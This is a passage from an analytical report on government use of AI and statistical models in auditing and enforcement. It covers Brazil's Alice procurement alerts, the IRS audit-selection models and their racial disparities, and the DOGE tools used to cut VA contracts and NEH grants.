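The reasons are in *Matriz de Evidências*, an annex that lists the alerts and the auditors' verdicts. The most common alert flagged notices for medicines as improperly demanding a manufacturing certificate from bidders. In nearly every case the notice required the certificate only after the contract was awarded, which the auditors did not consider a fault. One notice did not mention the certificate at all. Other alerts objected to a demand that bidders prove their paid-up capital, when the buyer wanted the proof only at the signing of the contract,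 as another law required. The text search had matched the wording of these requirements without accounting for when they applied.

The certificate alert appeared in at least seven different months. The people who maintain the test either were not receiving the ministry's verdicts or were not changing the test. The ministry still concluded that its results reinforced the tool's effectiveness.

Twenty-nine alerts from one ministry, many about the same hospital's notices, are not enough to establish the precision of the whole system. Alerts must also pass a further filter before they trigger a CGU audit, so a larger share of those may be correct. The false alerts did less harm than a false flag that stops a benefit payment, since each took some of an auditor's time and no bidder lost a contract because of one.

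### Alice 360 and the price of similar things

In 2016 CGU shared Alice with the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits the government from outside the executive. The court has since built Alice 360, which uses language models to check whether a price is too high. Fixed rules work poorly for this because two buyers may describe the same item in different words.

*ALICE360*, by Mendonça, Ramos and colleagues, describes software that checks prices in public purchasing. A language model extracts each item's description from the purchasing documents, and the software converts the description into a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar numbers. When an auditor or a nightly run submits an item, the software finds the past purchases with the closest numbers, and a language model checks that they are comparable. The software then uses a statistical test to determine whether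 the new price is out of line. If there are fewer than three comparable purchases, the result is "inconclusive".

One of the available tests uses the interquartile range, the gap between the prices a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the list. Suppose a hospital plans to pay R$9 for a box of tablets, and the middle half of comparable purchases cost between R$4.00 and R$5.20. The usual formula sets the upper limit at:

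limit = 5.20 + 1.5 × (5.20 − 4.00) = R$7.00

The software would flag the R$9 price. But any such method treats past prices as normal, so if most hospitals have been overpaying for the tablets, the limit rises and the software misses the overpricing.

Mendonça and colleagues report a precision of 94.1% on a limited sample of medicine, fuel and technology purchases. This is the share of retrieved items that were similar, not the share of overpricing alerts that were correct. The team planned to measure false positives and savings in the next stage.

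TCU's *ALICE 360 V2* (2025), a presentation from November 2025, describes a later version that was then in a pilot with eight audit bodies. The court's procurement auditors could complete four investigations in the three hours that one used to take. The court estimated a saving of US$3,255 a month per auditor by assuming 20 investigations a month and pricing the hours saved, so the figure measures staff time, not money recovered from suppliers. It also reports a "success rate" of 70–75% without defining success, and gives the same range for the software's ability to read scanned documents. User feedback was still informal. The most solid result is that auditors in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul found overpricing with the tool and confirmed it in field inspections.

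The estimates of money at risk are weaker. Mendonça and colleagues put public purchases in the twelve months to July 2024 at R$591 billion, of which R$133 billion showed signs of risk. The court's presentation gives R$476.75 billion and R$107.25 billion for the same period. The share at risk is 22.5% in both, the midpoint of the "20–25%" that Mendonça and colleagues mention, so the estimates seem to come from multiplying total purchases by an assumed rate rather than from adding up suspicious contracts.

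### Who gets the alerts

Alice 360 attaches an explanation to each alert, giving the statistical method, the price limit, the past purchases used and the reason for the result. Reformers want agencies to give claimants individual reasons of this kind, but Alice 360 gives them to auditors. The software keeps each audit court's data separate and handles alerts under secrecy rules.

CGU's alerts also stay within government. At the end of 2024 Alice had 891 users in 305 bodies, all of them public. CGU's own staff made up 44.6% of users, and the rest worked mainly in other executive bodies and the courts. The percentages in Borges and colleagues imply that about two users worked for a legislature. No bidders, journalists or citizens were among the users, although the alerts would clearly be useful to a firm shut out by a restrictive clause. Borges and colleagues cite a page on CGU's internal network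 for the description of the tests.

The public can still read the notices and some of the results. The newspaper that reported on the water bottles could cite CGU's audit report by number. But outsiders cannot see which notices set off alerts that nobody followed up, and there were thousands of those in 2025.

CGU has good reason not to publish raw alerts, because it would publicly accuse many honest officials if most alerts are as unreliable as the Defence Ministry's. It could still publish how many alerts each test raised and how many proved correct, without naming anyone.

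In 2025 CGU finished connecting Alice to the federal purchasing portal, so the officials who write notices can run the analysis themselves. This lets them correct mistakes before an auditor sees them, but it also lets a dishonest official reword a restrictive clause until the alert disappears. The database checks are harder to evade, because rewording a notice does not remove a company from the list of barred firms. If alerts fall after this change, CGU will need other evidence to tell whether notices have improved or officials have learned to hide the problems.

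### State audits that nobody followed up

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is using AI to examine audits that were already public. States, local governments, universities and non-profits that spend at least $1 million of federal money in a year must submit an annual audit. In May 2026 HHS announced a programme called AERO, which uses AI to review at least five years of these audits in all 50 states. HHS found serious weaknesses in financial controls that had gone uncorrected for three, four or more than five years, and hundreds of grantees that had submitted no audit.

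In *The Trump administration expands its use of AI in the hunt for healthcare fraud* (Associated Press, 2026), Gustav Chiarello, the HHS official in charge, said that an audit used to land "with a thud and no one does anything about it". In Heald's terms, the audits had been nominally transparent, and the software, which includes ChatGPT, made them effectively transparent to one reader, HHS. Asked about safeguards against mistakes, Chiarello replied that officials were assessing public reports and not uncovering new information. A state can therefore compare any accusation with its own audit, but his answer doesn't show how often the software misreads one.

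HHS has written to every state's governor and treasurer, and may withhold payments or end grants if problems persist. It considers estimates of savings premature, a more cautious position than most agencies take. Critics described a wider pattern in the administration's anti-fraud campaign, which has mostly targeted Democratic states, and officials admitted a major error in data they had used to justify an investigation of New York's Medicaid programme.

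HHS's *AI Audit Resolution Assistant*, an entry in the department's AI use case inventory, describes another tool, a language model that summarises audit findings and helps staff write the letters that formally resolve them. A grantee may therefore receive a decision partly drafted by the software that summarised the findings against it, which makes it hard to separate the tool's role in the audit from its role in the decision.

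Published sources on other countries describe AI tools but give few results. According to the OECD's overview, ChileCompra, Chile's public purchasing agency, uses language models in its procurement observatory to detect irregularities, and Portugal's Court of Audit is working with the OECD on machine-learning tools to direct its audits. The OECD's *Anti-corruption & public integrity* lists similar tools in Lithuania and in Bogotá, Colombia. Ukraine, unlike these countries, opens procurement dashboards to outside users. After consulting 15 institutions, Heyaca and Pallotta concluded in *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* (2026) that the field was at an early stage, with a gap between pilot projects and tools in daily use.

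### A test against random audits

None of these agencies compares its results with what would have happened without the tool. Economists have come closer to that comparison in studying corruption in Brazilian towns. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, trained a model to predict from a municipality's budget whether auditors would find corruption there. They used data from 2001 to 2012 and tested the predictions on cases kept out of training. The model combines many small decision trees, each added to reduce the errors of the earlier ones.

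Ash and colleagues then simulated audits and found that choosing the municipalities with the highest predicted risk would have caught almost twice as many corrupt ones as choosing the same number at random. In a working-paper version, they also tried a rule that audited each political party's municipalities at the same rate, and the gains were similar. An agency accused of partisan targeting, as HHS is, could adopt a similar rule with little loss in detection.

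The result is more credible than most because Brazil had chosen municipalities for audit by lottery, so the training data did not reflect investigators' hunches. The lottery audits also serve as the comparison group, showing how much corruption auditors find when municipalities are picked at random.

The study is a simulation on past data, so the mayors did not know that a model would score their budgets. A mayor who knew could move spending to a line that looked less suspicious. Brazil would also need to keep choosing some audits by lottery, because otherwise the next model would learn only from the places that this one chose.

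CGU could test Alice in a similar way. It lacks the staff to audit most of the purchases it flags, so it could choose some audits at random from flagged notices of similar value and compare what the government finally paid with and without an audit. In 2025, 79,311 purchases by the bodies CGU audits raised no alert, and auditing a random sample of them would show what the tests miss.

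## Independent audits and statistical tests of tax enforcement models

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, randomly audits a sample of returns through its National Research Program. The sample represents all taxpayers, including honest ones. Similar audits would show CGU what Alice misses. The IRS uses the results to set the formula that ranks other returns for audit, and researchers later used them to study why the agency audited Black taxpayers much more often than others. Two watchdogs, one working for Congress and one inside the Treasury, also inspect the agency's models.

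### From one formula to several models

Since 1969 the IRS has ranked individual tax returns with a formula called the Discriminant Index Function (DIF). The formula comes from discriminant analysis, which uses returns that auditors have already checked to find the weights on each entry that best separate the returns they corrected from those they left alone. The IRS applies these weights to new returns, and a higher score means an audit is more likely to find something to correct. IRS managers do not count DIF as AI, but *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes it as meeting the definition of supervised learning, which trains on past cases with known outcomes.

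The IRS used DIF to pick about 29% of the field audits that its division for small businesses and self-employed people closed in fiscal year 2023, and the share varies widely from year to year. Other audits begin when, for example, a return doesn't match an employer's records or the IRS is already auditing the taxpayer's business partner.

After DIF ranks the returns, the IRS has to decide which entries on each one to audit, if any. Staff called classifiers used to do this by hand, and they reached different conclusions about the same returns. In 2017 the IRS began building a model to replace them. It learns how the lines of a return usually relate, computes an expected amount for each line the taxpayer filled in, and gives higher risk scores to lines further from that amount. The examiner receives the three most suspicious items along with the return, and can ignore them or add others. The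 IRS trains the model on every individual return for the year, except those it suspects of identity theft, and runs it about six times as returns come in.

A second model for individual returns would select which returns to audit as well as which lines to examine. It combines the risks on all the lines of a return into one score, on the assumption that people who cheat understate income or overstate expenses. In a pilot, the audits it selected brought in more tax per hour of work than those selected by the existing method, but more of them found nothing wrong. The IRS had not decided whether to use the model when TIGTA reported.

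The Line Anomaly Recommender, which the IRS introduced in March 2021 to find returns for new examiners, applies similar reasoning to corporations with assets between $10 million and $250 million. Suppose a manufacturer reports $3 million in repairs, while companies with similar figures elsewhere on their returns usually report about $800,000. The $2.2 million gap raises the risk score for that line, and the return as a whole also gets a score. The company may have understated its profit, or it may have repaired flood damage. Classifiers then read the returns, without seeing the scores, and decide which ones are risky enough to offer to examiners.

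The model trains on current returns, not audit outcomes, so it measures how unusual a return is. Like Alice 360, it would miss an error that most companies made. The inspector general therefore urged the IRS to feed audit results back into its models.

The last model covers the largest partnerships, which pay no income tax but pass profits and losses to their partners, sometimes through many layers of other partnerships. For tax year 2021 the IRS identified 1,617 candidates for audit. The model searched their returns for outliers, such as unusually high expenses. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) reports that tax specialists told the developers which kinds of transaction were risky. The IRS sent 150 returns to classifiers and chose 82 partnerships for audit, nearly all from that group. The 82 partnerships had average assets of more than $10 billion.

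### Why the criteria are secret

The IRS keeps its selection criteria secret on the grounds that taxpayers would game them, and Congress has written that argument into law. Under a 1981 amendment to section 6103 of the tax code, no law requires the agency to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. A 1998 law requires the IRS to explain its general criteria to taxpayers but lets it leave out details that would harm enforcement. Taxpayers can therefore learn that a computer scores their returns, but not how. In Britain, the tax authority refused to confirm whether it used AI in letters about tax relief, and a tribunal ruled against it in the Elsbury case.

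The same secrecy limits what the public can read of TIGTA's work. In its published 2025 report, TIGTA blacked out details that its own staff could read: the data used to train the Line Anomaly Recommender, the characteristics that make a partnership "large", and part of the description of how the individual selection model works.

Some of these deletions make sense, because a partnership that knew the size limit could split in two to stay under it. The case for deleting the passage about testing is weaker. According to the report, the IRS tested the Line Anomaly Recommender on past audits before using it, but the next lines are blacked out. If they contain the test results, the deletion protects very little, because a company could not lower its score by learning how often the model had been right.

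### Whether the models beat the methods they replaced

The IRS judges its selection methods mainly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without a correction to the return. If every correction reflects a real error, precision is 100% minus the no-change rate. For partnerships, the no-change rate rose from 44% for tax year 2014 to 47% for tax year 2021, although the later figure may fall as more audits close, because audits that find nothing tend to close sooner. These rates cover all partnership audits, however the IRS chose them, so they are weak evidence of how well any one model performs.

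| Model | What it does | Test before use | Results in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual classification | Picks items to audit on returns that DIF selected | Controlled trial against manual classification | No regular comparison with the old method |
| Individual selection | Would pick returns to audit | Pilot found more tax per audit hour and more no-change audits | Not in use as of the 2025 report |
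| Line Anomaly Recommender | Scores mid-sized corporations' returns | Past audits, with no randomized test | No separate figures |
| Large partnerships | Scores the largest partnerships' returns | Tests, but no pilot | 82 audits, most still open in December 2025 |

TIGTA concluded that the IRS had no adequate process for showing that its models did better than earlier methods or achieved their aims. The inspector general did not find that the models performed badly. IRS managers pointed to the tests in the table, but all of these took place before the models went into use, and tax law and taxpayers' behaviour change over time. The IRS agreed to set up a plan for measuring performance, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance.

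The models are hard to test partly because audits take a long time to finish. For tax year 2021, audits using the individual classification model's suggestions began in October 2022, and the model's last run was in February 2023, when few of those audits had finished. Audits of mid-sized corporations take more than a year on average. But the IRS already has much of the data it would need. When examiners close an individual audit, they list each adjustment and the amount. The agency could check how often each suggested item led to a correction, and how often examiners found errors in items the model had not suggested.

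The IRS has begun reviewing a sample of large partnership returns that its model rated as having no risk. The invented benefit agency needed this check to find its 200 missed frauds. But the IRS rejected a GAO recommendation to create new codes for tracking the results of these audits, which would have made them easier to compare with those of other audits.

The most concrete gain so far is in staff time. Automating classification let the IRS move 14 classifiers to audit work, which managers estimated could bring in $26.1 million a year in additional tax. This estimate assumes that the extra examiners will be as productive as expected, but it doesn't depend on the model choosing items better than the classifiers did.

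A better model is also of limited use if the agency has few people to act on its scores. TIGTA found that the number of partnerships with at least $10 million in assets rose from 140,577 in tax year 2011 to 334,686 in 2023, while the share that the IRS audited fell from 2.7% (about 3,800 audits) to less than 0.1% (fewer than 335). The 2023 rate may still rise, but the rate was already 0.1% for 2019. The agency had planned a tenfold increase from that level by 2026. Then Congress withdrew most of the extra money, and the unit that audits partnerships lost more than a fifth of its 1,079 staff during 2025. TIGTA also found that the IRS had not analysed all large partnership returns when choosing the 82, because it lacked the resources.

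### An incomplete list of systems

Outsiders can learn which AI systems the IRS uses from the AI use case inventory, a public register that US agencies must publish. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined both this register and a longer internal list, which had 126 uses in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022. Of the 126, 61% were still in development. The IRS had marked 65 of these uses as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research projects. The remaining 61 match the number FedScoop counts for the IRS in the Treasury's latest public inventory. A supplement from GAO (2026) describes 57 uses whose details could be made public.

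The public can therefore see fewer than half of the entries, and GAO found that the internal list itself left out several AI tools that officials said the agency had contracted to help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the system was meant to benefit the agency. Work on a system for spotting possible insider threats among users of IRS computers began in November 2022, but the system did not appear on the list until June 2025.

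Some delays were innocent, because the government kept changing its definition of AI. Its 2023 guidance required agencies to list every regression model, however simple, but its 2024 guidance did not, so a model could drop off the list while the agency was still using it. That matters for tax because a formula as simple as DIF can determine who is audited.

In September 2026 the inspector general found gaps in the records of individual systems. The report, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* (number 2026-208-059), was issued on September 24, according to Targeted News Service. The inspector general examined the documents for five uses of AI and found no record of testing for four of them, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). Managers said that staff had checked the quality of the data, and acknowledged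 that better records would probably improve decisions about risk. The inspector general found that managers had not made it a priority to document the checks. The checks may have been thorough, but auditors cannot review them without records. Under Caputo's proposed dossier, the agency would need such records before a court gave it any deference.

The IRS agreed to standardize these checks and promised to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for the high-impact AI it already uses, meaning systems whose output can seriously affect people. The White House budget office had set an April 2026 deadline for minimum safeguards on such systems. IRS policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses, but lets officials certify pilot projects to go ahead without one or more of the safeguards.

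The IRS is losing people who could do this work even as it plans to use more AI. Its research and analytics unit told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full or part time. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not assessed the risks of some of them. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the head of the agency is nonetheless promoting an "AI-first IRS" after it lost more than a quarter of its staff in 2025.

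### Race in a system that does not record it

Researchers at several universities, rather than either watchdog, discovered the racial disparity that led to the biggest public change in IRS audit selection. They worked with Treasury economists, who had access to the tax files, and released their findings in January 2023. In the published version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2025), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues examined about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and 780,000 audits. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

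Tax returns do not ask about race, so the team first had to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They used the person's surname, first name and neighbourhood, with government and other data on how common each is among different groups. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black. The person's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, and Black people are three times as likely as others to live in the neighbourhood. If the name and the neighbourhood are independent within each group, the odds are:

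odds = (0.30 / 0.70) × 2 × 3 ≈ 2.57

This gives a probability of about 72% that this person is Black. Classifying everyone above some cut-off as Black would misclassify many people and distort the comparison, so the team calculated two estimates instead.

Suppose half of taxpayers have an 80% probability of being Black, and the IRS audits 1% of them. The other half have a 20% probability and an audit rate of 0.4%. The first estimate counts each person partly in both groups, in proportion to the probability. It gives an audit rate of 0.88% for Black taxpayers and 0.52% for others, a ratio of 1.7. The second draws a straight line through the two audit rates and extends it to people who are certainly Black or certainly not. This gives 1.2% and 0.2%, a ratio of 6.

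The first estimate is too low if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who are Black face more audits. The second is too high if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. When both conditions hold, the true disparity lies between the two estimates. The team tested the conditions with records from North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register. The range is wide, but even its lower end is a large disparity.

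Most of the disparity came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers that can exceed the tax they owe. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but this explained only a small part of the disparity. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers far more often than others.

A simulated program that always audited the returns with the most unpaid tax did not audit Black taxpayers at a higher rate, which suggests that greater underreporting by Black claimants does not explain the disparity. The simulation used the National Research Program's audits, which show how much tax people owed whether or not the IRS would normally have picked them. Some common design choices did widen the disparity: minimizing the no-change rate (the share of audits that find no change in tax owed), looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid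 tax, and limiting audits of more complicated returns.

A program's objective affects which returns it selects for audit. If one return has a 90% chance of a $1,000 error and another has a 40% chance of a $6,000 error, a program that minimizes the no-change rate (the share of audits that leave the tax owed unchanged) audits the first. A program that looks for unpaid tax audits the second, because its expected error is $2,400, compared with $900 for the first. In the simulations, programs that minimized the no-change rate selected more Black taxpayers. The complicated returns often included business income, which costs more to audit, and the people who filed them were disproportionately not Black.

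The evidence for the disparity is stronger than the evidence for its cause. The simulations show that these design choices can produce a racial gap without any information about race, but they do not directly test the program the IRS was running.

TIGTA rightly treats a high no-change rate as a sign of inefficiency and a burden on honest taxpayers, but the finding suggests that a model tuned only to lower that rate could move audits towards people with small, easily proven errors. The pilot of the individual selection model produced more tax per hour but also more audits that found nothing. The inspector general's 2025 audit covered effectiveness and did not test whether any model treated racial groups differently. The report says the Line Anomaly Recommender uses every return in its category "to mitigate bias". This avoids an unrepresentative sample, but the credit audits show that a system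 can produce a racial disparity even without that problem.

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told the chair of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial research indicated it might be auditing Black taxpayers at a disproportionate rate. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits of people claiming the earned income tax credit and several other credits, and would test changes to how it selected people for audit. Cutting the number of these audits reduces the overall disparity, but who gets picked for the remaining ones depends on the new selection method.

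In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2021 executive order that had told agencies to look for racial inequities in their programmes. Researchers would need to repeat the study on later returns to find out whether the 2023 changes worked, and only the government can give them the files. Kleinberg and colleagues were right that outsiders can find disparities in a system that they could never find in a single official's decisions, but here it took a team with government access to find them.

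### The Australian tax office

The Australian National Audit Office, which reports to parliament, reviewed the country's tax office in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) and judged its arrangements for adopting AI only partly effective. In May 2024 the tax office had 43 AI models in use. For 74% of them, it had not completed a data ethics assessment, its own review of whether a use of data is fair and justified. The tax office agreed to all of the auditors' recommendations.

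The Australian auditors and the American inspector general found much the same problem. Staff had built and run models without keeping the records others would need to judge them. Both reviews were mainly about governance. An assessment on file is useful evidence that someone considered whether a model was fair, but the auditors did not measure error rates for different groups of taxpayers, as Elzayn and colleagues had done, so a tax office could complete all 43 assessments and still have an unnoticed racial disparity.

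### What a taxpayer under audit can find out

An American taxpayer under audit learns which items the IRS is questioning and, if the examiner makes changes, receives a list of the adjustments and the amounts. The taxpayer can dispute the adjustments with receipts and appeal. The IRS does not have to disclose the score that led to the audit, and the examiner may not know it. The classifiers who review the Line Anomaly Recommender's choices do not know the score, so they could tell a company little more than its own accountant could about why its return stood out.

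Congress and IRS managers can learn from the watchdogs' reports that the agency lacks evidence for its models, and the public can learn that the models exist. Taxpayers who read the reports would learn that an unusual entry can raise a score, but not whether this happened in their own case. Similarly, a Black claimant can now learn from the study of race that the IRS audited people like them at several times the normal rate, but can't tell whether their own audit was one of the excess ones.

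Secrecy about selection does little harm to most taxpayers if the audit itself is fair. It does more harm to people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, because the IRS often withholds the money until they prove that they qualify. For them, selection itself is a penalty, and the argument that secrecy prevents gaming is weakest where a flag stops a payment.

The IRS can give a specific reason when the check is simple. In October 2023 it wrote to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets contained a discrepancy, such as an opening balance that did not match the previous year's closing balance. Each letter identified the problem and gave the partnership 30 days to explain or correct it. According to TIGTA, the IRS accepted 138 replies and rejected 182, and 163 partnerships did not respond. In April 2024 officials decided not to audit any of the partnerships that had not responded or whose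 replies were rejected, because the IRS had too few staff and too little time before the legal deadline.

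## Case reports of AI used to judge contracts and grants

The IRS could give partnerships a specific reason for its letters because the balance-sheet check was simple arithmetic. Officials can now ask a language model much vaguer questions, such as whether a contract is essential or a grant promotes diversity, and get answers about thousands of documents within days. Most of the evidence on three such projects, two in the United States and one in Albania, comes from reporters, litigants and prosecutors.

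### The "munchable" contracts

In February 2025 President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk, assigned Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, to review them. ProPublica (2025) reports that he started on March 17 and wrote a tool the next day, using AI to help with the code. The tool looked for contracts the department could drop, which he labelled "munchable".

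The tool sent each contract to a general-purpose OpenAI model twice, first to extract basic facts such as the contract number and total value, then to decide whether the contract was "munchable" and write a short justification.

GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool 'Munching' Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) describes how Lavingia's instructions sorted contracts into levels. Level 0 was direct patient care, such as bedside nurses, which the model was to spare. Level 1 included consultants whose work the department's own staff could not do. The levels marked for cutting included diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes and anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care". Lavingia also listed tasks that staff could easily take over, described "soft services", and asked the model to consider whether prices were reasonable.

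ProPublica reviewed these instructions with experts in AI and government purchasing. Lavingia had not defined "core medical/benefits", "necessary consultant" or DEI. He had not told the model which contracts federal law requires or what the government normally pays. One passage seems to date from an earlier run. Lavingia guessed that a DOGE colleague had complained after that run that the tool wasn't aggressive enough. The clarifications that responded to past mistakes all dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Correcting only this kind of mistake is likely to increase the number of contracts flagged wrongly.

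### What the model read

The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. For a contract and annexes totaling 150,000 characters, that would be less than 7% of the text. The opening pages of a government contract contain mostly summary information. OpenAI had models that could process more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the department was already paying for.

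The effects are clearest in a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients. The model returned "not found" for every field it was supposed to extract, but still flagged the contract, citing a lack of evidence of clinical support and assuming the work was administrative. In effect, it treated missing information as a reason to cancel. The contract describes the lifts as critical safety devices.

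Other flags followed from the instructions. The model marked internet service for the department's offices as munchable because it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and staff could probably provide it themselves. It described another contract as essential for accurate medical records and billing, but flagged it as a soft service. It also flagged a core part of the department's purchasing system. It flagged very few contracts for DEI, probably because the first pages of a contract rarely mention it.

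The worst factual errors were in contract values. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It sometimes read an outdated version of a contract or picked up an unrelated number. The correct values were available in public databases such as USASpending. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the errors.

### More than 2,000 flags, about 600 cancellations

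The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025 VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, and Democrats on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs counted 655. ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of the cancelled contracts were on the tool's list. One was for maintaining a gene sequencer that researchers used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for blood analysis for a research project.

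The department says in its defence that people made the decisions. Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said the employees responsible for each contract, contracting officials and senior leaders all took part in several rounds of review. Lavingia said nobody ended a contract "without human review".

The published numbers are not enough to show whether this is true. If only the two dozen contracts that ProPublica matched came from the list, the department had cancelled about 1% of what the tool flagged. If all 655 cancelled contracts did, it had cancelled about a third. The higher figure is unlikely, because DOGE was already picking contracts to cancel before Lavingia arrived. Either way, most of the flagged contracts were still running in June 2025, but reviewers may have rejected the flags or not got to them yet. The department could settle this by publishing the flagged contracts with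 the decision on each.

VA staff told ProPublica that the process was so opaque they couldn't see who made the final decision to end a contract. In the rounds of cuts before the tool existed, one employee had only a few hours to justify keeping a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters, about 40 words. These accounts are about the earlier rounds, so they show how the department had treated objections but not how it handled the tool's list.

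### Who could see the munchable list

In late March 2025, with Musk's approval, Lavingia posted a version of the tool's code, including the prompt, on his personal GitHub page. He hoped this would let anyone see how the department was thinking about cuts. Some contractors found the code and wrote to ask why they had lost contracts or how they could keep them.

But the department had not disclosed that AI was helping to choose contracts, so most contractors had no reason to look for the code. The code also did not show which contracts the model had flagged. ProPublica got that information from a source, who supplied internal documents, the code and the results of early runs. Without the results, nobody outside government could have discovered that the model had valued 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. DOGE dismissed Lavingia in May 2025 after he gave an interview about his work, and he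 agreed to discuss the tool with ProPublica on the record only after his dismissal.

Congress learned less from the department than ProPublica did from its source. ProPublica reports that the department gave lawmakers inaccurate lists of cancelled contracts, with dozens missing. "The simplest thing is to send us a list," said Senator Angus King, who sits on the committee that oversees the department. The legislators were asking only which contracts had ended. The department had that information in its own records, and it is much easier to provide than an explanation of why a model flagged a contract.

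### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In early April 2025 the holders of more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and writers, received notices ending their funding. Fortune (2026) puts the cuts at more than $100 million, about half the agency's yearly budget. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, oversaw the cuts, looking for grants linked to DEI, "environmental justice" or "gender ideology".

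According to SDNY Blog, which covers the federal court in Manhattan, DOGE gave ChatGPT a short description of each project and asked whether the project related to DEI, with a brief explanation. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) describes the search as one for grants related "in any way" to DEI. The question left the model to supply a definition of DEI and set no minimum for how closely a project had to relate to it. A history of almost any minority could therefore qualify. Building repairs apparently could too, since Fortune's example of a cancelled grant is $350,000 for a heating and air-conditioning system.

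The prompts in both DOGE projects left DEI undefined, but this mattered much more for the grants because the models were reading different kinds of text. A contract's opening pages seldom mention diversity, whereas a grant description immediately identifies a book's subject, such as Asian American writers.

ChatGPT did not produce every label. The American Historical Association's *Grants Implicated by Equal Protection Claim* (2026), an exhibit filed by the plaintiffs, gives a "DEI rationale" beside each grant's description. The rationale for Say Burgin's *Can't Jail a Revolution*, a study of how the authorities criminalized civil rights protest, is "NEH identified DEI involvement", which suggests that the label came from the agency's own rating of its grants. It is therefore uncertain how many of the 1,400 grants would have survived without ChatGPT.

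### "No distinction" between ChatGPT and the government

On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the grant terminations were unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. She found that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants, although the agency's chair had signed the notices. She also held that the cuts violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by targeting projects' viewpoints, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by treating race, religion or sex as grounds for losing money.

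The government had argued that any sorting by viewpoint came from ChatGPT and that the tool was only an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected this, writing that "there is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether the explanations made sense.

McMahon's ruling rejects the excuse that worried Fourcade and Gordon, that officials would say the computer decided. In that court, at least, a government that adopts a model's answer is responsible for it. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and the finding that DOGE lacked authority would have made the cuts unlawful even if its staff had read every application themselves. The ruling concerns who is responsible for a model's output, not whether citizens have a right to see the algorithm. A better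 definition of DEI would not have made the cuts lawful, because the judge objected to the criterion itself.

The plaintiffs are pursuing their own appeal, but it concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes. Oral argument was due on May 29, 2026, according to the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs (ACLS, 2026).

Grant holders learned through discovery how DOGE had picked them. Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. ACLS and two other scholarly associations filed the documents on March 6, 2026, eleven months after the notices went out. They include depositions (sworn pretrial testimony) from two DOGE staff members and two NEH officials, a spreadsheet that rates grants high, medium, low or not applicable for DEI involvement, and another that records DOGE's own review. Later that month McMahon let the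 plaintiffs repost videos of the DOGE depositions because they showed "public officials acting in their official capacities", as Law360's *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al* (2026) reports.

Scholars can now look for their own projects in the spreadsheets, but VA contractors can't do the same for their contracts. Even so, an entry stating only that the agency "identified DEI involvement" gives a scholar nothing specific to dispute. It took a lawsuit by national associations to obtain the spreadsheets, and a small museum would have struggled to bring one alone.

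### A minister who has yet to judge a tender

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual minister called Diella, put it in charge of overseeing all public procurement, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). The government's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) had launched Diella as a chatbot that January. It used technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*, 2026).

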